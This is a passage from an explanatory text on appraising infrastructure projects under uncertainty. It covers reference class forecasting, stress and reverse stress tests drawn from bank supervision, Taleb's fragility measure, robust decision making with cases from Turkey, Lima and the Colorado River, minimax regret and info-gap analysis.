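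### The British rule of 2026

The UK government now tells public bodies to base the adjustment on the average errors in their own past forecasts or in those of similar bodies. A body without such evidence can use the government's published generic values. The errors include those in forecasts of benefits and construction time as well as cost.

A body that records the error of every finished project, not just the average, can also use those records to set the range it tests. The British guidance describes how to find a road's P90 by ranking comparable roads from cheapest to most expensive and taking the cost of the one at the 90th percentile. This works only if the roads are about the same size, because otherwise the ranking mostly reflects their length. Ranking them by overrun avoids the problem. Promoters of transport projects can find the full curves behind the 2020 uplifts in a workbook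 in the Department for Transport's *TAG*.

The guidance lets a body reduce the adjustment as it identifies and prevents specific risks. This makes sense, because otherwise the sponsor would pay for prevention and still budget for the damage. But the promoter usually judges whether a risk is under control, and Nalcor had set aside most of its 33 strategic risks because it judged that they were. Flyvbjerg wanted planners to reduce uplifts only when audits of finished projects showed that overruns had fallen, with exceptions for a few projects with very strong evidence. His rule is safer for a body with a poor record, but it gives promoters little credit for careful ground surveys.

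Australian guidance leaves more to judgement. The Transport and Infrastructure Council's *Australian Transport Assessment and Planning Guidelines* recommend applying cost uplifts in a sensitivity test if there is evidence of optimism. The uplifts therefore don't change the headline result, and decision makers see their effect only if they look at the test.

### Whether the method improves forecasts

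Oxford Global Projects reviewed the published tests and concluded that the method forecasts better than conventional estimating, especially early in planning. The same consultants calculated the uplifts, and the studies they reviewed vary a lot in quality.

The best studies of reference class forecasting test it on projects that were not used to set the uplift. Bayram and Al-Jibouri calculated uplifts from three quarters of a set of 420 Turkish building projects and applied them to the remaining quarter, where the adjusted forecasts were closer to the final costs than the unadjusted ones. Reference class forecasting did best before design, but statistical models based on the projects' features did better once designs existed. Batselier and Vanhoucke compared methods on 56 construction projects and found reference class forecasting more accurate than Monte Carlo simulation. The most accurate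 reference class was made up of projects from the same company.

Other evidence is weaker. Two studies of British offshore wind farms found that projects would be more likely to finish within a larger budget and a longer schedule, but any increase would have that effect. At Sydney Water, 11 projects estimated by workshop and simulation finished 3.5 percent below their contract budgets on average, while 30 conventionally estimated projects finished 5.2 percent above. The comparison was not randomized, and the workshop method uses the outside view only through participants' memories of earlier jobs.

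Some results favour other methods. A study of 44 Australian road projects found that combining reference classes with ordinary contingencies was more accurate than using ordinary contingencies alone, but less accurate than the workshop method. This comparison is also rough, because the two samples differed a lot. In a study of one bridge, a forecast that combined the inside and outside views was more accurate than either alone.

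The most useful test would compare the outcomes of British projects approved since 2004 with the uplifts their promoters applied. De Reyck and colleagues asked for this kind of evidence in their review, and for a check of the 2020 uplifts on projects outside the sample. They could not run one themselves because the data are confidential.

### Which projects count as similar

Critics of reference classes point out that someone has to decide which projects are similar, and that this decision can change the result. In Flyvbjerg's 2004 classes, a guided bus on wheels counts as a road and one on tracks as a railway. If the example project were a guided bus, its P80 cost would be 132 on wheels, a comfortable pass, and 157 on tracks, a narrow fail. Flyvbjerg accepted that such cases need judgement but warned that discretion could let optimism back in. A government can reduce this risk by fixing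 the classes in advance, as the British uplifts do.

Oxford Global Projects used statistical tests to decide which groups to pool. For example, it found no significant difference between British and foreign railways and combined them. But with only 18 British railways in the cost data, the test could easily miss a real difference. De Reyck and colleagues note that the tests focused on medians, although the groups may differ mainly in their worst cases. They recommend using British data wherever there are enough projects, because British budgets go through the same approval stages. The choice matters for roads, where the P80 is 37 percent for the 202 British projects and 47 percent for all 977.

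Size also affects which projects are comparable. The national rail operator's database holds 5,294 completed projects, mostly maintenance and improvements, with a median cost of £650,000. Oxford Global Projects recommends its rail uplifts only for projects above £7 million, and De Reyck and colleagues doubt that the 2020 uplifts suit smaller projects in general.

### Old records and generous budgets

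A reference class of finished projects is always out of date. The newest railways in the 2020 class date from 2011, and its bridges and tunnels go back to 1927. The age of the projects matters little if forecasts have not improved, and Flyvbjerg found no improvement in his international sample. But for an agency whose forecasts have improved, such as the US Army Corps of Engineers, older projects make the uplift too large. An agency that measures its own errors gets more relevant data, but not always much newer data, because a large project that finishes this year may have been appraised a decade ago.

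A more serious objection is that if a project team knows its £100 million estimate comes with a £32 million uplift, it has less reason to control costs and contractors have more reason to ask for extra money. Flyvbjerg raised this himself in 2004, and recommended that local sponsors pay part of any overrun and that independent reviewers examine the appraisals. A funder can also include the uplift when deciding whether to build but keep the extra money in a central reserve, so that the team has to justify each request for it.

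Large uplifts may also distort the choice between projects, as the British actuaries' professional body argued in Local Transport Today's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017). Uplifts that differ by project type can improve a ranking, as in the earlier example of a railway and a road, but uplifts based on a few projects change it for no good reason.

### Small classes and missing extremes

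Flyvbjerg set the minimum at about ten projects, while Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 too few and calls 20 to 30 a robust class. De Reyck and colleagues asked for better evidence for that claim. Whether 20 is enough depends on which percentile the analyst wants to estimate.

Suppose a body ranks 20 past projects from lowest to highest overrun and uses the 18th as its P90, because two of the 20 had higher overruns. If the next project comes from the same population, its overrun is equally likely to fall into any of the 21 gaps below, between and above the 20 recorded overruns. Three of these gaps are above the 18th project, so the chance of exceeding this "P90" is 3 in 21, or 14 percent. The chance is 2 in 11, or 18 percent, with ten projects and 11 percent with 100. A P90 read this way from a small set of past projects is therefore too low on average, even if every record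 is accurate.

A class of 20 past projects has a 36 percent chance of containing none of the worst 5 percent of projects, and an 82 percent chance of containing none of the worst 1 percent. If the tail is fat, these projects add the most to the average cost, but percentiles calculated from a class without them don't reflect them.

A percentile can also hide losses that occurred in the reference class. In the 2020 data, two in ten train purchases finished late, but the P80 for delay is zero because eight in ten were on time. A promoter who plans for the P80 would therefore allow for no delay.

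An organization with 20 or 30 finished projects can use them to correct its average error and to estimate a P50 or P80. For the top of the range, it should use a larger set of projects, such as the 977 roads or 355 railways in the international data, even though they are less similar to its own. Using the larger set may overstate the organization's risk, but using a set with no extreme cases will understate it.

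## Stress tests and reverse stress tests

A stress test starts with an event that could raise a project's cost, delay its opening and depress demand all at once, such as a contractor's bankruptcy, and follows the effects through every input. A sponsor can use an uplift from past projects to decide how much money to set aside, but not to identify such events.

An analyst can add 60 percent to the cost in a sensitivity test without giving a reason, so the opening date and the demand forecast stay the same. If the analyst instead assumes that the main contractor goes bankrupt, they must also work out how long the site would stand idle, what a replacement would charge and how many future users would make other arrangements in the meantime.

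The analyst also checks whether the sponsor can keep paying until the project opens. Suppose the example project's sponsor is a small city that can raise at most 140. In one scenario, bad ground delays the opening by two years and adds 35 to the cost, and demand is 10 percent lower. The benefits are worth 130 and the cost is 135, so the NPV is −5, but the city can pay. In another scenario, a building boom adds 45 to the cost and nothing else changes. The NPV is +11, but the city runs out of money 5 short of completion. The project's time savings for users cannot repay a lender, so the city may be unable to raise the last 5. It would then have spent 140 on something nobody can use. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2016) point out in *Big is Fragile* that a dam that is 90 percent complete is worth no more than one that was never built.

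### Severity rules for banks

Bank supervisors have written detailed rules for stress tests, partly because earlier tests failed. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, found in *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* that banks' tests had estimated losses much smaller than the actual ones. Its current guidelines, *Stress testing* (2026), call for scenarios that are "sufficiently severe but plausible", with a supporting narrative and variables that are consistent with one another.

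The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises British banks, is more specific. Its statement *The Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)* (2015), in the version that takes effect in January 2027, calls for a severe downturn scenario from each bank. The events should be hypothetical, but the bank should base their size on "the most adverse movements in individual risk drivers" over a long period.

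The PRA uses "stress testing" for changes to single inputs and "scenario analysis" for changes to several at once, while the Basel Committee uses "stress testing" for both. Changing several inputs at once also works for projects.

| What a bank does | What a project's analyst can do |
|---|---|
| Invents a severe event and sizes it by the worst past movements | Invents an event and takes the overrun, delay and benefit shortfall from the worst similar projects |
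| Keeps the variables consistent with the story | Lets a recession lower builders' prices as well as demand, unless the sponsor has already signed the contracts |
| Looks three to five years ahead | Covers construction and the first years of operation |
| Counts only money that would be available in the scenario | Leaves out loans and grants that a crisis could remove |
| Calculates the result before and after its own countermeasures | Shows the result with no rescue, then with cuts the sponsor could and would make |
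| Repeats the test at least once a year | Repeats the test at each approval stage and when bids arrive |

Separating the two results matters because an assumed remedy can hide a loss. If the city could drop a side branch in the bad-ground scenario, it would save 10 and give up benefits worth 4, raising the NPV from −5 to +1. A summary that reported only the +1 would show a pass. But if the builders found the bad ground after finishing the branch, the city could not make that saving.

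### Working back from failure

A reverse stress test starts with the failure and searches for its causes. The PRA Rulebook's *Reverse Stress Testing* requires a bank to identify "adverse circumstances which would cause its business plan to become unviable" and to assess how likely they are. If the risk is higher than the bank is willing to accept, the bank must act to reduce it.

The PRA counts a bank as having failed when the market loses confidence in it and it can no longer do business, which may happen well before its money runs out. The equivalent for a project is when its lenders refuse to lend more. A sponsor can reach this point while the project still has a positive NPV, as the city did in the building boom.

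The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a reverse stress test in 2026 and described it in *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). It asked each of 110 banks to devise a geopolitical crisis that would lower the bank's core capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. The banks could not assume any new government support.

For the example project, the reverse stress test starts from an NPV of zero. Adding a delay of d years to the earlier break-even line for the cost overrun c and the benefit shortfall b gives

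156.2 × (1 − b) / 1.04^d = 100 × (1 + c)

The formula assumes that the sponsor pays on time and that the project still delivers 25 years of benefits after a late start. The table shows the largest overrun the project can absorb in each case.

| Delay | Benefits as forecast | 10% lower | 20% lower | 30% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 41% | 25% | 9% |
| 2 years | 44% | 30% | 16% | 1% |
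| 4 years | 34% | 20% | 7% | Fails at forecast cost |
| 6 years | 23% | 11% | Fails at forecast cost | Fails at forecast cost |

The analyst then looks for events that lead to these combinations. A recession that cuts demand by 30 percent is not enough on its own, because the project can still absorb a 9 percent overrun and builders' prices would probably fall. An energy shock is more dangerous, since it can make steel and cement more expensive and also discourage travel. If it raises the cost by 25 percent and lowers benefits by 20 percent, the project only breaks even, and that assumes no delay.

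A long delay can cause both a loss of users and a cost overrun. If the project opens four years late, a rival route may have taken a fifth of its users, and a cost overrun of only 7 percent would then make it fail. Four more years of site costs and interest would almost certainly exceed that. The table therefore overstates how much delay the project can survive, because it treats the overrun as independent of the delay.

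The analyst can use the reference class to judge how likely failure is. This means dividing each past project's ratio of actual to forecast cost by its ratio of actual to forecast benefits, then counting the projects where the result exceeds 1.56. The method requires cost and benefit records for the same projects, and such records are scarce.

### Past projects that reached the breaking point

Ansar and colleagues did a simpler version of this count for 245 large dams. The typical dam had a forecast BCR of 1.4, so a 40 percent cost overrun would bring it down to 1. They found overruns at least that large in 47 percent of the dams, compared with 14 percent of roads, 25 percent of bridges and tunnels and just over half of rail projects.

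These shares reflect cost overruns alone. If every dam also fell short of its forecast benefits by 11 percent, the average shortfall for dams, the break-even overrun would drop to about 25 percent (1.4 × 0.89 = 1.25). The median overrun was 27 percent, so more than half of the dams would have failed to break even.

Ansar and colleagues also argue that a delay can make a dam uneconomic even without a cost overrun. Dams opened 2.3 years late on average, but it would take a delay of 8.6 years to reduce a BCR of 1.4 to 1 at a 4 percent discount rate, or 3.5 years at 10 percent. An average delay is therefore dangerous mainly because it also raises the cost.

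Several things went wrong together at the Yacyretá dam, between Argentina and Paraguay. Work began in 1973 under a treaty between the two countries, but they did not complete the dam as planned until 2011. From 1998 it ran at 60 percent of its intended capacity. The electricity also sold for less than the 30 dollars per megawatt-hour set in the treaty, and the World Bank calculated a large negative NPV. The bank's auditors found that its appraisal had overlooked the risk of slower growth in demand. Slow demand and low prices probably had a common cause, since buyers pay little for extra power when they already have enough. A similar combination undermined the case for Muskrat Falls.

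Large investments can also endanger their sponsors. ThyssenKrupp, a German steel company, spent over 11 billion dollars on entering the American and Brazilian markets. By June 2012 its survival was in doubt, and it had to raise new capital, partly by selling its American steel plant to rivals at a steep discount. An appraisal of the plant's NPV alone would not have covered the risk to the company's survival.

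Official interest in stress tests for public projects is growing. *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a blog post from the British government's actuaries, recommends stress tests, scenarios and adaptable plans for policies and projects whose effects unfold over decades. It gives no worked example.

### Losses that grow faster than the error

All the tests so far depend on how far the analyst moves the inputs. Nassim Taleb, a writer and former options trader, and four co-authors from the International Monetary Fund proposed a check that also measures how quickly the damage grows. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, compare the result at a chosen value with the average of the results at equal distances above and below it. With f(x) for the result at value x, and Δ for the distance,

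H = [f(x − Δ) + f(x + Δ)] / 2 − f(x)

Suppose delays of 0, 2 and 4 years add 0, 20 and 60 to the example project's cost, in present value. The cost rises faster as the delay lengthens because contractors first charge for idle crews, then make claims, and later the sponsor has to replace suppliers. The added costs at 0 and 4 years average 30, compared with 20 at 2 years, so H is 10. If no delay and a four-year delay are equally likely, the expected added cost is 30, even though the average delay is two years. If all three delays are equally likely, the expected added cost is 26.7, still above 20.

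A short delay saves less than a long delay costs, so uncertainty adds to the expected cost. Taleb and colleagues call such a position fragile. For a fragile position, H is positive if the result is a cost and negative if it is a profit or an NPV. In the earlier example of a widened range of costs, the results lay on a straight line, so low costs offset high ones and the average NPV did not change.

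For the example project's NPV, the delay costs come on top of the loss from later benefits:

| | No delay | 2 years | 4 years | Average of 0 and 4 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPV without delay costs | 56.2 | 44.4 | 33.5 | 44.9 | +0.4 |
| NPV with delay costs | 56.2 | 24.4 | −26.5 | 14.9 | −9.6 |

Without delay costs, the project looks slightly better than robust, because discounting means each further year of delay reduces its present value by a little less. If the delay costs follow a smooth curve through the three points, the break-even delay drops from just over 11 years to about three.

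A narrow range can make a curved cost look almost straight. On the same smooth curve, a delay of d years costs 5d + 2.5d², and H is 2.5 × Δ². The usual 20 percent test around a two-year delay runs from 1.6 to 2.4 years, where the costs are 14.4 and 26.4. Their average is 20.4, compared with 20 at two years, so H is only 0.4. With a step of one year H is 2.5, and with two years it is 10. A sudden jump is even easier to miss. If a permit lapses after three years, a test that stops at 2.4 years will miss the effect entirely.

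Taleb and colleagues found this pattern in stress tests of 12 large American banks. They made a severe scenario slightly worse and slightly better, moving each input in steps of its mean deviation (its average distance from its mean). One bank's H was −2.0 percentage points of capital when credit growth, credit losses and income all moved by one step, and −12.3 when they moved by two. On a smooth curve like the one for delay, doubling the step would only have quadrupled H. When the inputs moved one at a time by one step, the three values of H added up to only −0.5, so most of the −2.0 came from moving the inputs together.

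The check also changed the order of the banks. One bank had the second-largest loss in the scenario but ranked tenth for fragility, while another ranked seventh for loss and second for fragility. The check therefore adds information, but the researchers did not compare the rankings with later failures, so they did not show that it predicts failures better.

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, claim that the check outperforms ordinary stress tests, and point out that the bank Dexia got into trouble days after passing one. They advise testers to keep widening the step. In this paper they define H as a ratio, which is 30 / 20 = 1.5 for the delay. The ratio is awkward for an NPV because it becomes very large when the middle value is near zero, so the difference suits projects better.

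Taleb and Douady accept that the check cannot find a variable that the model leaves out. This limit is serious for project appraisal because in an ordinary spreadsheet the NPV falls in a straight line as cost rises or demand drops, so H is zero for both. The analyst will find the dangerous curvature only after adding the costs that produce it, such as idle crews, claims and refinancing.

### Plausibility, hindsight and tests without consequences

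Somebody has to decide which events are plausible, and a promoter has reasons to choose mild ones. When the ECB let banks write their own scenarios, the severity of the shocks varied widely. The ECB warned that if a bank needs an implausibly large shock to reach the target loss, the bank may be safe or its model may not respond enough. The same two explanations are possible when a promoter reports that only an 11-year delay could make the project fail.

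British supervisors deal with this by publishing a scenario that sets a minimum severity. Each bank must design its own tests, but they must be at least as severe as that scenario for its type of business. The Bank of England's *Stress testing non-systemic banks and building societies* explains that these scenarios change with the financial cycle and are typically harsher when conditions are good. A finance ministry could publish similar minimum scenarios for projects, which would take the choice away from the promoter.

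In a reverse stress test, a promoter can also pick an absurd cause of failure and then dismiss it as unlikely. A funder can prevent this by asking for the mildest combination of errors that would make the project fail, measured against past errors. For example, Flyvbjerg and Bester's average errors across project types are 43 percent for cost and 17 percent for benefits, and the dams' average delay is 2.3 years. The example project's NPV falls to zero at about 70 percent of these errors, or a cost overrun of 30 percent, a benefit shortfall of 12 percent and a delay of just over a year and a half.

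Critics also say that testers copy the last crisis. Taleb and Douady argue that past data cannot show the right level of stress, since the worst event on record had no precedent when it happened. The ECB based its target loss on past crises, and the conflicts that banks mentioned most often, such as an escalation of the war in Ukraine, were already in the news. This objection applies less to a reverse stress test because the breaking point comes from the project's own figures. For projects, the more common mistake has been to test conditions milder than those already seen, as the 20 percent rule does for a railway or a dam.

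Decision makers can still ignore a severe result, especially one without a probability. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on institutions stress testing* (2018) report that many supervisors saw too little connection between banks' stress tests and management decisions. A probability from a reference class would make a result harder to dismiss, but some events have no reference class.

Supervisors can also require action based on the result. The PRA can tell a bank to hold enough extra capital to stay sound through a severe scenario, after allowing for realistic countermeasures. Likewise, if a plausible scenario costs 150 and the city in the example can raise only 140, a funder could require it to arrange another 10 of credit before signing contracts. The funder could also agree in advance on the conditions that would stop the project. At Yacyretá, a 1985 review gave the World Bank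 good advice to reassess the dam. The Bank's auditors later found that, before the main construction was too far advanced, there had been a good case for stopping on several occasions, but the Bank carried on each time.

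## Choosing among options when probabilities are not trusted

The stress tests in the previous section push one project until it fails, but they do not show whether a different design would have survived. A sponsor who distrusts every probability still has to choose an option. Several methods test all the options against many possible futures to find one that does tolerably well in most of them.

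The parties to a decision face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely future events are, which model links their actions to the outcomes, or how much the outcomes are worth. The definition comes from a 2003 book by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation. Bonzanigo and Kalra applied it to World Bank projects in *Making Informed Investment Decisions in an Uncertain World* (2014).

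Infrastructure Australia treats risk and uncertainty as two ends of a spectrum and says that further investigation can often move an uncertainty towards the risk end. Data on cost overruns from 977 past roads do this for the cost of a new road, but no such record exists for the flow of a river in 2050.

The US Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains why probabilities are hard to trust for the Colorado River, where the bureau runs the largest dams. (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty.) To calculate the chance that a reservoir will drop below a critical level, the bureau first has to choose a set of possible river flows. It could assume that the last 30 years will repeat or that the river will keep shrinking. The calculated chance depends heavily on this choice, and scientists do not agree on which set is right.

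Appraisals seldom compare options when probabilities are not trusted. Bonzanigo and Kalra reviewed ten randomly chosen World Bank energy and transport projects approved between 2002 and 2011. The appraisals usually evaluated only the preferred option in detail, and often varied its inputs by only 20 percent. All ten named delay as a key risk, but only two included it in the economic analysis. The sample is small, but it fits the wider pattern of testing a favoured option over narrow ranges.

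Testing only the preferred option can hide a better choice. Suppose the sponsor of the example project could build a smaller version for 50 instead of 100. Its lower capacity would limit benefits to 6 a year. If demand matches the forecast, the full project has an NPV of 56 and the smaller version 44. If demand is half the forecast, both produce benefits of 5 a year, so the full project has an NPV of −22 and the smaller version +28.

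### Robust decision making

Lempert and his colleagues developed robust decision making to make such comparisons on a large scale. Decision makers and analysts first list the options, goals and uncertain inputs, and set a lowest and highest value for each input. A computer then draws hundreds or thousands of futures, each with one value for every input, and calculates the result of every option in every future.

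The analysts can count how often an option meets its goals, or measure its regret:

regret = best NPV that any option achieves in that future − NPV of this option

The next step is scenario discovery, a search for the conditions that separate the futures in which an option fails from those in which it succeeds. A common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the edge of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among those left. The result is a short description of the conditions, such as "low prices and expensive fuel". The decision makers ask only afterwards whether these conditions are plausible enough to justify choosing another option.

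The chosen bounds affect the description less than they affect the count of failures. The table shows the share of futures in which the example project's NPV is negative when futures are spread evenly between the bounds.

| Range of cost | Range of yearly benefits | Futures in which the project fails |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 8 to 12 | 0% |
| 80 to 150 | 5 to 15 | 24% |
| 80 to 200 | 5 to 15 | 40% |

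In both wider cases the project fails when its yearly benefits are below 6.4 percent of its cost. Raising the upper cost bound from 150 to 200 changes the share of failures but not this condition. With the narrow bounds the project never fails, so the search finds no condition. Narrow bounds therefore hide possible failures here, as they do in an ordinary sensitivity test, and running hundreds of simulated futures can make the analysis look more thorough than it is.

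### A Turkish power plant in 500 futures

Bonzanigo and Kalra tried the method on a project the World Bank approved in 2006 to repair a power plant at Afsin Elbistan in Turkey that burned lignite, a low-grade coal. The original appraisal estimated a rate of return of 25 percent, and at least 14 percent in every sensitivity test, against a required 12 percent. It concluded that the repair would be the cheapest option "under any scenario".

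The researchers rebuilt the appraisal model and compared the repair with four new plants in 500 futures, varying seven inputs. The repair was the cheapest of the five options in 269 futures, and its rate of return fell below 12 percent in 99. Using scenario discovery, they found that 73 of these 99 failures occurred when electricity sold for less than 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour and lignite cost more than $6.30 a ton. Both conditions held in 92 futures.

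The original tests raised the lignite price to at most $9.08, although the mine had charged $11.46 two years earlier, when its output was low. Bonzanigo and Kalra still judged the repair reasonable, because the government could lower the price by running the mine at about two thirds of capacity. They also found that a new gas plant would miss the 12 percent target under more plausible conditions. The new analysis supported the original choice but gave the government a reason to watch the mine.

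The range for the repair's construction cost, however, was narrow at the top, with an upper bound of $1,030 million, almost the same as the highest cost in the original tests, $1,024.5 million. Bonzanigo and Kalra based this bound on a published average overrun of 28 percent and on the Bank's energy experts, who thought 50 percent possible. They concluded that construction cost mattered less than fuel and electricity prices, but they tested overruns only up to 50 percent, and Muskrat Falls overran by 63 percent.

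The range for electricity prices was 4 to 10 cents and the original forecast was 5, so most futures had prices above the forecast. About a third of that range lies below the 5.9-cent danger level, compared with almost three quarters of a range from 3 to 7 cents. The researchers warn against reading 99 failures in 500 futures as a 20 percent chance of failure, and this example shows that the share of failures depends partly on the range chosen. By 2009 the actual price was 10 to 11 cents, at or above the top of their range.

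Small changes in the model also affected the result. In the rebuilt model, which used slightly different price series, the original tests at 4 cents for electricity and about $9 for lignite pushed the return below 12 percent.

The repair never happened, because of a legal dispute with a company that had held a concession for the plant since 1999. The appraisal had mentioned the dispute, but none of the seven inputs represented it.

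### Lima's water plan

*Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to projects in Lima before the money was spent. The city's water utility, SEDAPAL, was considering 14 projects, including reservoirs, tunnels and treatment plants, that would cost about $2.7 billion. It wanted to meet at least 90 percent of monthly demand 90 percent of the time in 2040.

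The researchers combined the highest and lowest projections of population and water use per person to get a range for yearly demand of 730 million to 1,790 million cubic metres. They varied past river flows by −60 to +90 percent, the extremes of monthly rainfall change in 15 climate models. They drew 300 futures from these ranges and simulated each one with and without three projects that might be impossible to build for legal or environmental reasons.

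Without new projects, the system would fail if demand exceeded about 920 million cubic metres, well below SEDAPAL's forecast of 1,125 million. But the city did not need all 14 projects. If the difficult projects were feasible, the best ten cost $1.83 billion and met the target in as many futures as the best set at the full budget, which cost $2.48 billion. One of the reservoirs reduced total supply in dry futures because it took water from a river that another plant could use better.

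Three projects belonged to the best set under every condition in which the target could be met, and Kalra and colleagues advised SEDAPAL to start with these. The others could wait until the utility knew more about demand, river flows and the difficult projects. By their account, the study led SEDAPAL to accept that it could save 25 percent, postpone less urgent projects and pay more attention to reducing demand. One co-author worked at SEDAPAL, so the account is not independent, but it describes a specific change in the plan. The World Bank's *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019) later applied similar methods to the utility's drought plan.

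Construction costs were the same in all 300 futures. One combination of a reservoir, tunnel and treatment plant accounted for $767 million of the $794 million cost of the three priority projects. If it overran by 75 percent, the average for dams, the extra $575 million would use up most of the $650 million saved. An analysis can therefore test a very wide range of rainfall and still treat the promoter's cost estimate as certain.

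### The Colorado River in 2026

The largest recent application is to the operation of existing dams, not the decision to build one. The rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the two main reservoirs on the Colorado, expire in 2026. For its draft analysis in January 2026, the Bureau of Reclamation tested each alternative set of rules in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. It ranked the alternatives by the share of futures in which they met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above an elevation of 3,500 feet in every month.

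Scenario discovery then gave thresholds that people could compare with the past without agreeing on a probability. Under one alternative, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how the bureau went beyond the historical record by adding climate model projections and a reconstruction of a 16th-century drought to its set of futures. At least half of the 400 sequences contain dry spells of two to 20 years that are worse than any since 1906.

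The bureau still used judgement to choose the sequences. From one source of 5,600, it removed 996 very wet ones because it doubted their high flows, and its selection procedure has no matching filter for very dry ones. Filtering out only wet sequences is cautious for a shrinking river, but it affects the share of futures in which each alternative succeeds. A different set of sequences could change the ranking of alternatives with similar scores.

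The bureau had intended to adopt rules that would last about 20 years, but the analysis did not bring the seven states that share the river to an agreement. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), published in July, its preferred alternative is now a ten-year framework under which it would set new operating rules about every two years. The states disagree partly about who should take less water, and simulating more futures cannot settle that.

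Researchers have also used these methods on proposed dams. Ray, Bonzanigo and colleagues tested a planned hydropower plant on the Arun River in Nepal and found that climate change was not the critical uncertainty (*Multidimensional Stress Test for Hydropower Investments Facing Climate, Geophysical and Financial Uncertainty*). Oberrauch applied robust decision making and info-gap analysis, described below, to a real hydropower project, and used Swiss records of cost overruns to represent cost uncertainty. In those records, small plants exceeded their estimates less often than large ones but tended to have more extreme overruns. Analysts can therefore use past projects to set bounds on cost even when they have no probabilities for rainfall or prices.

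### Minimax regret

Unlike robust decision making, which leaves the final choice to people, minimax regret is a rule for choosing an option. The analyst finds each option's largest regret over all the futures and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies this rule to the example project, the smaller version and the no-project option, with regrets in brackets.

| Yearly benefits if capacity allows | Full project | Smaller version | No project |
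|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −22 (50) | 28 (0) | 0 (28) |
| 10 (forecast) | 56 (0) | 44 (12) | 0 (56) |
| 14 | 119 (0) | 44 (75) | 0 (119) |
| Largest regret | 50 | 75 | 119 |

The rule picks the full project because the smaller version would miss too much if demand boomed. This choice depends on the highest demand in the table. If the analyst thought benefits could not exceed 12 a year, the smaller version's largest regret would drop to 44, and the rule would pick it instead.

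Cost has an even stronger effect. Suppose the analyst adds a future in which demand is as forecast but both versions overrun by the same percentage. The full project remains the best choice under the rule until costs in that future reach about 2.3 times the estimate. Above that, the smaller version is best, and above about 4.2 times, building nothing is best. More than one large dam in ten has exceeded 2.3 times its estimate, and Visegrad cost 52 times its estimate. With a fat tail, the choice under the rule therefore depends on how extreme a case the analyst includes.

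An option that nobody would choose can also change the answer. Suppose the sponsor could patch up the existing facility, with an NPV of 60 if demand is low and zero otherwise. The patch has a maximum regret of 119, the same as building nothing and the highest of any option. But adding it raises the full project's regret under low demand from 50 to 82, so the smaller version now has the lowest maximum regret, at 75. A promoter could influence the result by adding or removing such options.

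Supporters of the rule can reply that it needs no probabilities and is less pessimistic than choosing the option with the best worst case, because it also counts missed gains. Counting missed gains helps the full project in the table. Analysts can also reduce the influence of one extreme future by comparing, for example, the level that each option's regret stays within in 90 percent of futures. The result then depends on how many extreme futures they sampled, so someone still has to judge how much weight those futures deserve.

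### Info-gap analysis

Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, proposed a method that requires no outer bounds. The analyst starts from the best estimates and lets the errors grow until an option no longer delivers a required result. With r for the required NPV and h for the size of the error,

robustness = the largest h for which NPV is at least r, whatever the errors up to h

In the example, h is the percentage by which cost can exceed its estimate and demand can fall short. The full project's robustness is (56.2 − r) / 256.2. The smaller version can tolerate larger errors, partly because demand can drop by 40 percent before that version has spare capacity.

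| Required NPV | Full project can bear | Smaller version can bear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 52% |
| 20 | 14% | 42% |
| 40 | 6% | 7% |
| 50 | 2% | Cannot reach it |

The 22 percent matches the joint margin from the earlier sensitivity tests. Info-gap analysis extends the switching value to several inputs and options, and shows the trade-off between NPV and robustness. A sponsor who only needs to break even should build the smaller version, while one who needs an NPV of 50 has to build the full project and accept almost no room for error.

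The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap decision theory since 2006. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, Sniedovich (2010) showed that it is a simple case of the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. He also argued that it measures only local robustness, or how well an option copes with errors around one estimate. In *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, he points out that its users apply it where the estimate is poor and the range of possible values is vast, and calls this "voodoo decision-making".

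In the example project, the more robust option depends on the estimates the analyst starts from. If the sponsor requires an NPV of 40 and the demand forecast is worth 10 a year, the smaller version is slightly more robust. With a forecast of 14 a year, the full project can tolerate an error of 25 percent and the smaller version still only 7 percent. If the analyst instead starts from the average errors across project types (43 percent on cost and 17 percent on benefits), the full project fails even with no further error, while the smaller version can still break even with a further error of 29 percent.

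Ben-Haim has replied that the error can grow without limit, so the method does not assume that the estimate is nearly right. He also argues that his method, unlike a worst-case rule, does not require the analyst to know the worst case. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, disputes Ben-Haim's published answers one by one. Sniedovich (2022) objects to the method's inclusion in a book on deep uncertainty.

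Ben-Haim is right that the search has no fixed outer limit, but it stops at the first failure. An option that fails only in one narrow set of conditions near the estimate therefore scores worse than one that fails almost everywhere a little further out, so Sniedovich's objection still holds for a wide search. The objection matters less for a project whose NPV falls steadily as costs rise and demand drops, because once the project fails, it also fails at any higher costs and lower demand.

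For such a project, the main danger is a biased estimate, so the search should start from the reference-class average. Analysts also have to choose how fast each error grows, because using equal percentages for cost and demand is arbitrary. If the errors grow in proportion to the averages across project types, the full project breaks even when they reach about 80 percent of those averages, and the smaller version breaks even when they reach twice the averages.

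### How many futures, and which models

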